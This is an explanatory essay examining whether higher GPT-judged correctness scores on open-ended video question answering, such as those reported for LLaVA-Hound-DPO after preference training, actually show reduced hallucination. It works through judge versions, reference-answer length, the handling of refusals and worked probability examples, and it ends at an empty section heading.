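# Whether Higher Correctness Scores on Open-Ended Video Question Answering Show Reduced Hallucination

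## What a correctness score and a hallucination rate each measure

Video models are AI systems that take video frames and text as input and produce text. People use them to describe clips and answer questions about them. Like other language models, they hallucinate, meaning that they make fluent, plausible statements about things the video does not show. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to reduce hallucination with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. A model can give more correct answers without hallucinating less, but these groups have often judged their results by counting correct answers and have taken a higher count as a sign of less hallucination.

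*Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a video model. An encoder turns the frames into lists of numbers, a projector converts those into input for a language model, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the video, the question and the text the model has already written.

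Developers usually train video question-answering models in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) often follows. It uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same question and a label marking the better one. DPO makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, relative to a starting model, normally the SFT model. DPO has no separate measure of truth, so an answer's accuracy affects this training only through the labels. If the labeller prefers detailed answers, the trained model will tend to give more detail.

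### Four kinds of answer

In open-ended video question answering, a model answers questions about a video in its own words. Each question has a reference answer. A GPT judge, a language model that usually sees only the text and not the video, compares the model's answer with the reference and marks it. The correctness score is the share of answers the judge marks correct, or sometimes the judge's average mark.

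Hallucination is harder to define. *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as information that looks plausible but is factually wrong, such as a report of an object that is not there. *INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026) counts two kinds, contradictions of the video and contradictions of general world knowledge. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factual error. In one of its examples, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true but is still a hallucination because it contradicts the document. In another, a model whose training data ends in 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host. That answer is out of date and therefore wrong, but *HalluLens* does not call it a hallucination because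 it agrees with everything the model had access to.

*Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) used a grading prompt for captions that defines hallucination as content "not present or implied in the video". Similarly, an unsupported claim is a statement in an answer that the video contradicts or gives no basis for.

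Suppose a ten-second clip shows a woman slicing a carrot on a wooden board and tipping the slices into a pot. No dog appears in the clip. The question is what she puts in the pot, and the reference answer is "carrots".

| | No unsupported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | "Sliced carrots." | "Sliced carrots, while a dog watches from the doorway." |
| **Wrong** | "Something she has just cut up." | "Potatoes." |

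A correctness score and a hallucination rate match for "Sliced carrots" and "Potatoes" but differ for the other two answers. A judge given only the word "carrots" as a reference cannot check the claim about the dog, and will probably mark that answer correct. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of existing tests, arguing that one-word reference answers hinder the detection of hallucination.

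"Something she has just cut up" is true of the clip but omits the detail needed to answer the question, so the model loses a mark without adding anything false. The same can happen when the reference is incomplete. If the woman also throws in a pinch of salt, "salt" is a true answer that the judge may well mark wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that, for short text answers, a mismatch with the stored answer may only mean that the stored list lacks a valid answer, so it does not by itself establish a hallucination.

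The dog is an invented extra detail, but the main answer can also be correct without support from the video. If the camera never shows what falls into the pot, and the model correctly says "carrots" because soups often contain them, the answer gets full marks even though nothing in the video supports it.

### Abstention, and the unit of counting

A model can also decline to answer. "I can't tell from the video" makes no unsupported claim about the clip, but a test that grades answers only as right or wrong counts it as wrong. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), most tests of language models grade this way, which favours guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because developers optimise models to do well on these tests, and guessing when unsure improves the results.

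SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, has a third grade for this reason. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and also reports the share correct among attempted questions only. *Video SimpleQA* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to video, and its results show that models with the same correctness score can have different error rates. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both answered 53.7% of the questions correctly, but o4-mini answered 45.3% incorrectly and Gemini only 34.9%, because Gemini left 11.3% unattempted and o4-mini almost none. With a penalty of one point for each incorrect answer, Gemini would score 18.8 and o4-mini 8.4.

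The two sizes of LLaVA-NeXT-Video, an open video model, differ even more sharply. The version with 34 billion parameters answered 11.2% of the questions correctly, against 9.3% for the 7-billion version, but it also answered 83.8% incorrectly, against 52.9%. The smaller model left more than a third of the questions unattempted. These questions require outside knowledge as well as the video, so an incorrect answer is not always an unsupported claim about the video. Still, a model that attempts more questions can give both more correct answers and more false statements, and a correctness score counts only the correct answers.

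Hallucination rates are also ambiguous, since they can count either answers or claims. If one answer makes two claims and another makes ten, and each includes one unsupported claim, both count as hallucinated answers, but their claim-level rates are 50% and 10%. A model can therefore lower its claim-level rate by adding safe statements to its answers, even if it makes just as many unsupported claims. Counting answers instead favors short answers, because every added claim is another chance for error and one unsupported claim makes the whole answer count as hallucinated.

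In *Beneath the Scores*, Gong, Sun and Liu (2026) tested video agents, which search a long video for the relevant moment before answering, and used a tool to compare the claims in their answers with sampled frames. On one set of long videos, the tool flagged nearly every answer. Giving the agents the right stretch of video instead of a random one raised accuracy by about 17 points but barely changed the share of answers flagged. The researchers suggest this is probably because the answers contained many checkable claims and the tool checked them against few frames, so almost every answer had at least one claim that failed.

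### Why correctness looks like good evidence

There is still a serious argument for treating correctness as evidence about hallucination. A question about a video asks for a fact about it, so a model that answers wrongly has usually stated something the video contradicts, as in "Potatoes". Apart from abstentions, vague replies and faulty reference answers, a wrong answer is a hallucination, so a model with fewer wrong answers should have fewer hallucinations.

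Some researchers use accuracy to measure hallucination. Gao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding*, define hallucinations as responses that appear correct but are not. A GPT judge scores accuracy on their test, HAVEN, and they interpret higher accuracy as less hallucination. This is reasonable for HAVEN because most of its questions ask for a yes or no or a choice among options, which leaves little room for invented details.

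Even there, a high overall score can hide poor performance on one type of question. Some HAVEN questions conflict with the video and have no valid answer, so the model should reply that it does not know. Valley-Eagle-7B had the highest overall accuracy of the 16 models, 61.3%, but scored only 15.1% on questions of this type about events. GPT-4o-mini had a lower overall accuracy, 56.8%, but scored 62.1% on the same questions.

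The premise that wrong answers are mostly hallucinations has some direct support. Yang and colleagues asked eight open models 369 questions about world knowledge in videos, and asked each model how confident it was. Of the 888 wrong answers they could analyse, 797 (89.75%) had a stated confidence of at least 70%, and only 39 showed low confidence or explicit uncertainty. Models may report their confidence inaccurately, and the multiple-choice format pushes them to pick an answer, so the figure probably overstates how often a wrong free-text answer is a confident assertion. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that most wrong answers are admissions of uncertainty.

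Comparisons across models also suggest that more accurate models hallucinate less. *INFACT* includes tests of whether models keep their correct answers when frames are blurred or subtitles are misleading, and whether they change their answers when frames are shuffled in questions that depend on frame order. Across 14 models, accuracy on unaltered videos correlated with the combined result of these tests at r = 0.978. *MESH* (2025) reports that newer models with better video understanding also hallucinate less about a video's setting, although Oryx1.5-32B showed no notable improvement over its 7B relative despite having a better language model.

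A correlation of 0.978 is very strong, but it comes from models whose average accuracy ranged from about 42% to 77%. Across a range that wide, general ability probably raises all the scores together. The correlation therefore doesn't establish whether one model hallucinates less after a single round of training that improves its accuracy by a few points. The reliability tests also check whether a correct choice depends on the video, not whether a free-text answer contains invented details. Yang and colleagues caution that models of similar accuracy can perform differently on these tests, and they call clean accuracy insufficient on its own.

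### How both can rise together

A little probability shows what the argument leaves out. Let C stand for a correct answer, and H for an answer that contains at least one unsupported claim. The hallucination rate, counted over answers, is then

P(H) = P(H|C) × P(C) + P(H|not C) × P(not C)

Here P(C) is the correctness score, P(H|C) is the share of correct answers that contain an unsupported claim, and P(H|not C) is the same share among wrong answers. The case for correctness as evidence gives good reason to think that P(H|not C) is high. But concluding that hallucination falls when correctness rises also requires assuming that P(H|C) is lower than P(H|not C) and stays roughly constant, and a correctness score provides no information about either assumption.

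A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose correctness rises from 62.65% to 70.75%, the averages Zhang and colleagues reported for their model LLaVA-Hound before and after DPO. The other figures are invented. An unsupported claim appears in 80% of wrong answers both before and after DPO, and in 10% of correct answers before DPO.

| | Before DPO | After, if correct answers stay as clean | After, at break-even | After, if correct answers get worse |
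|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.65% | 70.75% | 70.75% | 70.75% |
| Correct answers with an unsupported claim | 10% | 10% | 18% | 30% |
| Wrong answers with an unsupported claim | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **Hallucination rate (answers)** | **36.1%** | **30.5%** | **36.1%** | **44.6%** |

The starting hallucination rate is 0.10 × 0.6265 + 0.80 × 0.3735, or 36.1%. Correctness then rises from 62.65% to 70.75%. If the share of correct answers with an unsupported claim stays at 10%, the hallucination rate falls to 30.5%. If that share climbs to 30%, the hallucination rate rises to 0.30 × 0.7075 + 0.80 × 0.2925, or 44.6%, even though the model answers more questions correctly.

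Training has turned a net 8.1 in every 100 answers from wrong to correct. Each of these is 70 percentage points less likely to contain a hallucination, which lowers the overall hallucination rate by 5.7 points. But the higher a model scores, the more its hallucination rate depends on what its correct answers contain. Correct answers now make up more than 70% of the total, so a rise of only 8 points in the share of them with unsupported content, from 10% to about 18%, would cancel the reduction.

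The inference still fails if the invented 80% is replaced with another figure. The break-even share would still be only about 20% if every wrong answer contained an unsupported claim, and under 15% if half of them did.

More unsupported claims among wrong answers could also, in principle, cancel the gain. If the share of correct answers with an unsupported claim stays at 10%, the share among wrong answers would have to rise from 80% to over 99%. Cancellation is more realistic for a model that often abstains. If only half of its wrong answers contain an unsupported claim at the start, because many of the rest are refusals, a rise to about 61% is enough. Training that replaces refusals with guesses could cause such a rise.

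The question is therefore whether P(H|C) is ever large and whether it changes. Results from Gong and colleagues suggest that it can be large. On a second set of videos, where their checking tool did distinguish between systems, 42–65% of the correct answers from three video agents lacked sufficient visual support. The agents' hallucination rates also differed by more than 20 points, while their accuracy differed much less. The exact percentages are doubtful because the tool relies on sampled frames, and these results don't compare a model before and after preference training. Still, P(H|C) varied too much between systems of similar accuracy to be treated as a constant.

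A model that writes out its reasoning can likewise misreport what it sees and still reach a correct answer. *MM-THEBench* (2026) finds that perception errors are more common in such reasoning than logic errors, but affect the final answer less.

Preference training could plausibly push P(H|C) up by making answers longer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that preference labellers often favour confident, fluent answers, and that rewarding length and confidence shifts a model towards detailed fabrication. Longer answers can raise P(H|C) even if the error rate per statement stays the same. If each detail a correct answer adds beyond the point in question has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, then with two such details, 9.8% of correct answers contain an unsupported claim, close to the 10% in the example. With four, the share is 18.5%, just past the break-even point,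 and with seven it is 30.2%.

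## How GPT-judged video question answering is scored

Exact match, the older rule for scoring a model's reply against a stored answer, accepts only identical replies, so a model that answers in full sentences fails even when it is right. Maaz, Rasheed and colleagues (2023) introduced a replacement in *Video-ChatGPT*, along with a conversational video model of the same name. They gave GPT-3.5 the stored answer and the model's reply and had it decide whether the two matched. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Raw Videos*, call this the predominant way to evaluate video models.

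### What the judge receives

Scoring takes two steps, and MBZUAI's *Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Video-based Conversational Models* provides a script for each. The first runs the video model on the test videos and saves its answers. The second, which doesn't use the video, sends those answers to an OpenAI model with the questions and reference answers, and computes the results.

The web page for *Track 1*, a 2024 contest on long videos that reused the method, prints the whole prompt. The judge receives a question, a "correct answer" and a "predicted answer". It decides whether the two answers "match meaningfully", accepting synonyms and paraphrases, then returns a yes or no and a whole-number score from 0 to 5 for how closely they match. Accuracy is the share of yes verdicts, and papers usually report the average score beside it. The prompt specifies a whole number but gives 4.8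 as an example, and Maaz and colleagues describe the scale as running from 1 to 5. More importantly, the prompt has no rule for statements that go beyond the "correct answer".

Maaz and colleagues applied the method to four existing datasets. The table combines their first results for Video-ChatGPT with statistics from *MMBench-Video* (2024), a later test with longer clips and answers. The statistics for TGIF-QA, which uses animated GIFs, cover the whole dataset, but Maaz and colleagues used only its FrameQA portion.

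| Dataset | Source of questions | Mean reference answer | Mean clip length | Video-ChatGPT: accuracy | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | Software | 1.0 word | 9.8 s | 64.9% | 3.3 |
| MSRVTT-QA | Software | 1.0 word | 15.1 s | 49.3% | 2.8 |
| TGIF-QA | Software and people | 1.5 words | 3.7 s | 51.4% | 3.0 |
| ActivityNet-QA | People | 1.3 words | 111.5 s | 35.2% | 2.8 |

In MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA, every reference answer is exactly one word. Many of their questions begin with "who" and can often be answered with a general word such as "someone", "man" or "woman". Most questions also require little of the video. *MMBench-Video* reports that GPT-4o kept between 80% and 90% of its average score on each of the four datasets when it was given one frame instead of eight. A model can therefore do well on these tests while misunderstanding much of what happens in a clip.

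Maaz and colleagues also built a test with longer answers, in which GPT-3.5 scores five qualities, including correctness of information and attention to detail. *Open-ended Hierarchical Streaming Video Understanding with Vision Language Models* (2025) reprints the correctness prompt, which requires the predicted answer to contain no misinformation and to "align with the video content". This is closer to a test for hallucination, but the judge still receives only the question, the reference answer and the predicted answer, so it can check alignment with the video only against the reference.

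Both tests remained in use in 2025. *ResNetVLLM* (2025) reports results on all four question-answering datasets. *Towards Video Thinking Test* (2025) keeps the prompt but counts an answer as correct if its mark is 3 or higher, instead of using the yes-or-no verdict. Text-only judging has continued into late 2026 with newer models as judges. *ReactionBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict people's reactions to videos, uses DeepSeek-V3.1 as its judge and acknowledges that direct factual checking is limited because the judge has no access to the video.

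### What a one-word reference leaves unchecked

For example, in one existing test item that Zhang and colleagues examined, their model LLaVA-Hound-SFT described the first half of a clip accurately, then added a quotation, "I'm not scared of space", that does not occur in the video. The item comes from a dataset whose reference answers are single words. The reference word may or may not match something in the description, but, like "carrots" in the earlier example, it provides no evidence about the addition. Training could make such additions more or less accurate without directly affecting the verdict.

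Longer references reduce the problem but do not remove it. Xu and colleagues built a test from edited TikTok-style videos, with reference answers that are often a sentence or longer. One question is how a cat's expression changes. The reference describes the cat swinging its head and moving its mouth as if talking, and calls it nervous and cautious. The model's much longer answer includes a tilted head, ears perking up, widening eyes and a tail "possibly twitching". The reference mentions neither the ears nor the tail, so a judge would have to guess whether those details are true.

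Judges also differ in how they treat such additions. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 sometimes lowered the score for details that went beyond the reference, whereas GPT-4 tended to score detailed answers highly based on its background knowledge. GPT-4's approach is often reasonable, since a true answer can contain more than the reference does. But background knowledge can only show that a detail is plausible, and hallucinated details, such as a dog in a kitchen doorway, are usually plausible too.

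### The same answers under different judges

"GPT-3.5" can also refer to different judges, because OpenAI released several versions of it. Zhang and colleagues scored seven video models with three of these versions, from March, June and November 2023. The table gives average accuracy on MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and TGIF-QA.

| Video model | March judge | June judge | November judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Hound-DPO | 82.03% | 70.75% | 77.61% |
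| LLaVA-Hound-SFT | 74.83% | 62.65% | 67.76% |
| LLaMA-VID, 13B | 72.36% | 61.65% | 64.22% |
| LLaMA-VID, 7B | 71.17% | 60.19% | 63.10% |
| Video-LLaVA | 71.02% | 59.70% | 62.89% |
| Video-ChatGPT | 68.87% | 58.43% | 60.96% |
| Chat-UniVi | 68.39% | 56.39% | 58.47% |

Video-LLaVA's score changes by more than 11 points even though the model is the same. That difference is larger than the 8.1-point gain from DPO that Zhang and colleagues report as their main result. But the seven models rank in the same order in every column.

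Scores from different papers can't safely be compared unless the same judge produced them. If one paper reported Video-LLaVA's score under the March judge (71.02%) and another reported LLaVA-Hound-DPO's under the June judge (70.75%), Video-LLaVA would appear slightly better. Yet under any one of the three judges, it trails LLaVA-Hound-DPO by at least 11 points.

Such mismatches were easy to make. Wu (2024) points out in *FreeVA* that the standard evaluation code requested "gpt-3.5-turbo", a name that OpenAI redirected to newer versions. The name pointed to the June version until 15 February 2024 and to a January 2024 version from the next day. Papers that used the same code a few weeks apart could therefore have had different judges, and many did not state which one they used.

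No fixed adjustment can correct the old scores. Wu tested an image model, LLaVA-1.5 13B, on video frames without any video training. Replacing the June judge with the January one raised the model's accuracy on MSVD-QA from 71.8% to 74.4%, but lowered it on ActivityNet-QA from 54.5% to 51.6%. The average mark on ActivityNet-QA rose from 3.46 to 3.54, so the two results that the judge returns for each answer can move in opposite directions. Scores on the companion test were much steadier, with the same model averaging 2.88, 2.90 and 2.88 for correctness of information under the March, June and January judges.

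The judge's version is probably not the only hidden difference between papers. Maaz and colleagues reported that Video-ChatGPT scored 64.9% on MSVD-QA. When Zhang and colleagues reran the model, it scored between 68.55% and 78.62%, depending on the judge. Wu infers from the dates that the original paper used the March version of the judge, but that version gave 78.62% in the rerun.

### Why comparisons under one judge hold up better

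A simple model of the judge explains why the ranking can survive such large shifts. Let t be the share of questions that a video model really answers correctly. The judge accepts a share s of the right answers, and mistakenly accepts a share f of the wrong ones. The reported accuracy is then

accuracy = s × t + f × (1 − t) = f + (s − f) × t

When the same judge scores two models, their scores differ by (s − f) × (t₂ − t₁). The more accurate model scores higher as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The gap in scores is smaller than the gap in true accuracy, and its size varies with the judge.

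If two models answer 50% and 60% of questions correctly, a lenient judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would score them 67.5% and 73%. A stricter judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would score them 50% and 58%. Both judges rank the models correctly, but comparing the weaker model's score from the lenient judge with the stronger model's score from the stricter judge would make the weaker model look 9.5 points better.

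The results from Zhang and colleagues fit this fairly well. DPO raises the score by 7.2 points under the March judge, which is the most lenient, 8.1 under the June judge and 9.9 under the November judge, so the gain is unlikely to be an artifact of one version. The rankings are less stable on individual datasets, where the models' scores are often close. On MSRVTT-QA, LLaVA-Hound-SFT ranks second of the seven models under the March judge and ties for fifth under the June judge.

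The cancellation works only if s and f are the same for both models, which is doubtful when their answers differ in style. Even with one judge throughout, if training makes wrong answers more persuasive, so that the strict judge accepts 20% of them instead of 10%, a model's score can rise from 50% to 55% while it still answers only half the questions correctly.

Xu and colleagues provide evidence that s and f do vary between models. They trained a version of the video model LLaMA-VID on extra data and tested it on ActivityNet-QA with two judges. The extra data raised its accuracy by 6.4 points with GPT-3.5 as the judge (from 47.1% to 53.5%), but by only 2.4 points with GPT-4 (from 39.8% to 42.2%). The retrained model ranked first among the open models under GPT-3.5 and third under GPT-4.

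The gap between the same LLaMA-VID version, before the extra data, and an older model, VideoChat, was 3.0 points under GPT-3.5 and 10.4 under GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore does not simply compress all differences, which would have been consistent with a common s and f. At least one of the judges must score some models' answers more leniently than others'. A training gain measured by a single judge can thus come partly from a shift towards the kind of answer that judge scores leniently. This matters particularly for preference training, which changes the style of answers as well as their content.

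### Agreement with human graders

Doubts about GPT-3.5 as a grader appeared within months of the method's introduction. *Zero-Shot Video Question Answering with Procedural Programs* (2023) calls GPT-3.5 grading suitable for measuring conversational ability but unreliable for accuracy, and reports that it often led to incorrect evaluations. The paper uses exact match instead, though it acknowledges that many questions have several valid answers. The choice of scoring method affects results considerably. *FocusChat* (2024) reports 63.7% for its model on MSVD-QA with a GPT-3.5 judge and 54.6% with exact match. Some of that difference must come from legitimate synonyms and some may come from the judge's leniency, but the two percentages alone don't show how much comes from each.

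*MMBench-Video* compared judges directly with people. Two of its developers scored Video-LLaVA's and GPT-4o's answers to 100 questions from 0 to 3, and the paper measured how far each judge's scores were from the human average.

| Judge | Mean error on Video-LLaVA's answers | Mean error on GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.89 | 0.685 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0.98 | 0.815 |
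| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 0.36 | 0.295 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 0.36 | 0.255 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.41 | 0.320 |

An error of 0.98 is almost a third of the scale. GPT-3.5 mostly scored answers too high, typically giving 2 or 3, and its errors were larger for Video-LLaVA, the weaker model. This makes the differences between models look smaller. On the full test, GPT-4o led Video-LLaVA by 0.31 to 0.36 points when GPT-3.5 scored the answers, and by 0.57 to 0.71 when GPT-4 Turbo did.

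The comparison is limited because it used only two raters, both developers of the test, and reference answers averaging 8.4 words. The errors might differ for yes or no verdicts against a one-word reference, where matching is easier but a long answer leaves more for the judge to interpret. Still, the comparison suggests that GPT-3.5 is poor at measuring changes of a few points and that GPT-4 is considerably better.

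A judge can agree well with people and still be poor at detecting hallucination, because people who grade from the same reference are also missing whatever it leaves out. In *ReactionBench*, three human raters graded 84 answers using the judge's rubric and references. The judge's agreement with an individual rater averaged 0.447, about the same as the agreement between two raters, 0.441. This suggests that the judge applies the rubric to the text much as people do, but it doesn't show whether the judge or the raters would detect when an answer describes an event that never happened in the video.

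Giving the judge the video helps only if the judge can understand it. *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (2025) tested video models as judges of answers from the Video-ChatGPT data. Video-LLaVA gave 3,917 of 4,000 answers a 4 out of 5, and on average it rated GPT-4o mini slightly below three older open models, including itself. GPT-4o used the whole scale and rated GPT-4o mini more than a point above the others.

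### Refusals, wrong answers and added claims

Right-or-wrong grading prompts can include a rule for refusals. The one in *Can Vision-Language Models Answer Face to Face Questions in the Real-World?* (2025) counts a refusal as incorrect unless the reference also says the question cannot be answered. The Video-ChatGPT prompt has no such rule, and Xu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often accepts refusals as correct.

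Xu and colleagues submitted the same reply to every question in their test, an apology that the model could not help with identifying or making assumptions about content in videos. GPT-3.5 marked it correct for 38.1% of questions about visual effects, 56.6% about funny videos, 57.3% about memes and 64.0% about games. LLaMA-VID's actual answers scored lower in all four categories. On the companion test, the apology scored 4.4 out of 5 for correctness of information, compared with 3.6 for GPT-4V. When GPT-4 was the judge, it never marked the apology correct in any of the four categories. Xu and colleagues therefore switched to GPT-4 and filtered out answers containing "sorry" or "apologize".

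With GPT-3.5 as judge, a model could score lower if it tried to answer questions it had been refusing, and higher if it refused more. Neither change in score would show how often the model makes unsupported claims.

The video test by Cao and colleagues uses three-way grading, which deals with refusals explicitly. An answer is correct if it contains all the key information in the reference and contradicts none of it. An answer is incorrect if it contradicts the reference, and heavily hedged replies such as "I think, although I'm not sure" also count as incorrect. An answer is "not attempted" if it lacks some of the required information but contradicts none of it. Under these definitions, "Something she has just cut up" would count as "not attempted" rather than incorrect as an answer about the carrots.

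Cao and colleagues also combine the grades into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model with fewer correct answers can therefore get a higher F-score if it attempts fewer questions. InternVL3-78B answered 33.7% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 32.8%, but Claude has the higher F-score, 35.6 to 33.8, because it left 16.0% unattempted.

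Three-way grading still misses most invented details. The carrot answer with the invented dog contradicts nothing in the reference, so it counts as correct. A stricter rule helps only if the judge also has evidence to check claims against. *Cortex* (2026) grades text answers with a prompt that marks an answer incorrect if it "adds a false claim". For questions about public facts, the judge may recognise a falsehood from its training, but that training gives it no information about an unfamiliar ten-second clip.

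Test designers have tried several ways to avoid this problem. *AutoEval-Video* gives GPT-4 a separate set of written rules for each question instead of only a reference answer, so the rules can cover particular mistakes. *MVBench* (2024) uses multiple-choice questions, which remove the need for a language-model judge but also remove the free text where a model might invent things. Other tests compare answers with detailed captions or check a description sentence by sentence.

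*Video-LevelGauge* (2025) includes a prompt close to what a hallucination test needs. The judge, GPT-4o, receives the video content and must reject any answer that contradicts it or "adds unsupported information". The developers used this prompt to check their reference answers while building the test.

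## LLaVA-Hound-DPO, trained and tested on GPT-judged answers

Zhang and colleagues released LLaVA-Hound-DPO in April 2024 and called it the first successful use of DPO on a video model. They named hallucination as one of the main difficulties in training such models, and reported that their method raised accuracy. Others took the higher accuracy as a sign that the method had dealt with hallucination. *VistaDPO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) credits the model with "improving video understanding and addressing hallucination issues". But Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often the DPO model hallucinates, so support for that claim has to come from the training method, the accuracy scores and two example answers.

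### From captions to preference pairs

Human preference labels are expensive; 10,000 of them cost $3,000 in an earlier project on image models. OpenAI's GPT-4V can grade answers from video frames, but it is slow and costs far more than a text-only model. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4V describe each video once, in a detailed caption of about 140 tokens, and gave that caption to a text-only judge in place of the video. Grading all the answers for DPO this way cost less than $20.

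GPT-4V captioned 900,000 videos from ten evenly spaced frames of each. Zhang and colleagues first trained an existing model, Video-LLaVA, to reproduce the captions. They then created LLaVA-Hound-SFT through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 240,000 video questions and answers that ChatGPT had written from the captions, along with 600,000 examples about still images.

To make preference pairs, they had the SFT model answer 20,000 of the video questions six times each. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0, a setting at which a model often picks tokens other than the most likely one. On one test, the SFT model scored 43.3% at this setting and 57.8% when it always picked the most likely token, so the pairs probably contain more mistakes than the model would normally make.

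ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) then graded the 120,000 answers. For each one, it received the question, the reference answer, the caption and the model's answer, then wrote a short explanation and gave a whole-number score from 1 to 5. In one example, the question is which symbol someone draws second on a sheet of paper. The caption mentions a yen sign and the model answered "dollar sign", so ChatGPT gave it a 2.

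For each question, Zhang and colleagues randomly picked one answer with a mark of 3 or more as the preferred answer and one with a lower mark as the rejected answer, although a diagram in their published version pairs the highest mark with the lowest. They skipped questions whose six answers all fell on the same side of the threshold. About 17,000 pairs remained, so the same model had given both a passing and a failing answer to roughly 85% of the questions.

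A mark below 3 does not necessarily indicate a hallucination, because ChatGPT combines relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness into one number. In the carrot example, "Something she has just cut up" could be rejected because it is incomplete. The answer with the invented dog could be preferred, because a caption is unlikely to mention that no dog was present, and the grading prompt has no rule for details missing from the caption. Still, a caption gives ChatGPT much more information than a one-word reference, and ChatGPT can use it to catch any false detail that the caption contradicts.

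### How DPO uses the pairs

For each pair, DPO computes a margin u and then a loss L, which training tries to make small:

u = β log [π_θ(y_w | x, V) / π_ref(y_w | x, V)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x, V) / π_ref(y_l | x, V)]

L = −E[log σ(u)]

V is the video, x is the question, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the SFT model assigns to it. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all pairs. Huang and colleagues derive the formula from an objective that rewards good answers and penalises movement away from the frozen copy. Zhang and colleagues set β, the weight of that penalty, to 0.1.

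At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, u is 0, σ(u) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected answer half as likely, u rises to 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693), or 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

The DPO loss does not include the marks themselves, so a pair marked 3 and 2 counts as much as a pair marked 5 and 1. The loss also treats each answer as a whole, summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, and does not identify which words led to the label. If a preferred answer contains one invented detail in an otherwise good description, DPO raises the probability of that detail along with the rest. DPO can still reduce invented details if they appear more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones, which depends on how well the judge detects them.

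### Checks on the reward

The captions are the judge's only evidence about the video, so errors in them can distort its scores. Zhang and colleagues had human annotators check the captions of 75 videos, and the annotators found 21 inaccurate details in 14 videos and 12 omissions in 8. One caption gives the text on a shirt as "Johnny's BBQ" when it is "Jimmy's BBQ". A video model that read the shirt correctly would contradict the caption and could lose marks.

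The true error rate may be somewhat higher. Another caption says a truck is approaching and its engine is getting louder, but the truck is driving away. The annotators listed only the direction as inaccurate, but GPT-4V saw only still frames, so it had no basis for the engine noise either.

Zhang and colleagues also compared ChatGPT's scores with scores from GPT-4V, which graded the answers using the video frames. They sampled 600 videos, each with one question and two answers from the SFT model, one that ChatGPT preferred and one it did not. After a content filter removed some items, 490 videos had scores for both answers. ChatGPT's scores averaged 2.9 and GPT-4V's averaged 3.5, with a correlation of 0.47.

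That correlation covers answers to many different questions, but DPO trains on comparisons between answers to the same question, where the correlation can be considerably lower. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a cheap judge's scores correlated at 0.49 with a stronger judge's overall, but at only 0.29 among answers to the same prompt.

The agreement on preferences is more relevant to training. GPT-4V preferred the same answer as ChatGPT in 286 cases and the other answer in 107, which is 72.8% agreement if we exclude ties, which seem to account for the remaining 97 videos. With ties included, GPT-4V agreed with 58% of ChatGPT's preferences. If the training pairs followed the same pattern and GPT-4V were always right, about 3,700 of the 17,000 pairs would have the worse answer labelled as better, and another 3,400 would pair answers of equal quality.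 DPO can learn from labels this noisy, as long as the errors are fairly random.

But GPT-4V is not an independent check, because it also wrote the captions. If it misread a shirt when captioning a video, it may well make the same mistake when grading an answer. No person graded the answers. And since both judges rated overall quality, they could agree on which answer was better while both missed an invented detail. The comparison supports using ChatGPT with captions as a cheap substitute for GPT-4V, but it doesn't show how many hallucinations either judge catches.

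### Gains on the existing tests

The main results use existing datasets and Maaz and colleagues' grading prompt, with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as the judge. The published version of the paper adds a fourth dataset, NExT-QA.

| Dataset | SFT: accuracy | DPO: accuracy | Gain in points | Average mark, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | 75.70% | 80.73% | 5.03 | 3.86 → 4.07 |
| MSRVTT-QA | 58.73% | 70.15% | 11.42 | 3.31 → 3.66 |
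| TGIF-QA | 53.51% | 61.38% | 7.87 | 3.30 → 3.46 |
| NExT-QA | 60.60% | 74.27% | 13.67 | 3.51 → 3.74 |

These are large gains for about 420 training steps, and on the first three datasets they appear with all three versions of the judge. The questions, reference answers and grading prompt differ from those used in training, so the DPO model can't have gained simply by learning the quirks of its own reward. It probably answers more of these questions correctly. But the reference answers in the first three datasets are mostly one word long, so the rest of each answer goes unchecked.

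### What Zhang and colleagues report about hallucination

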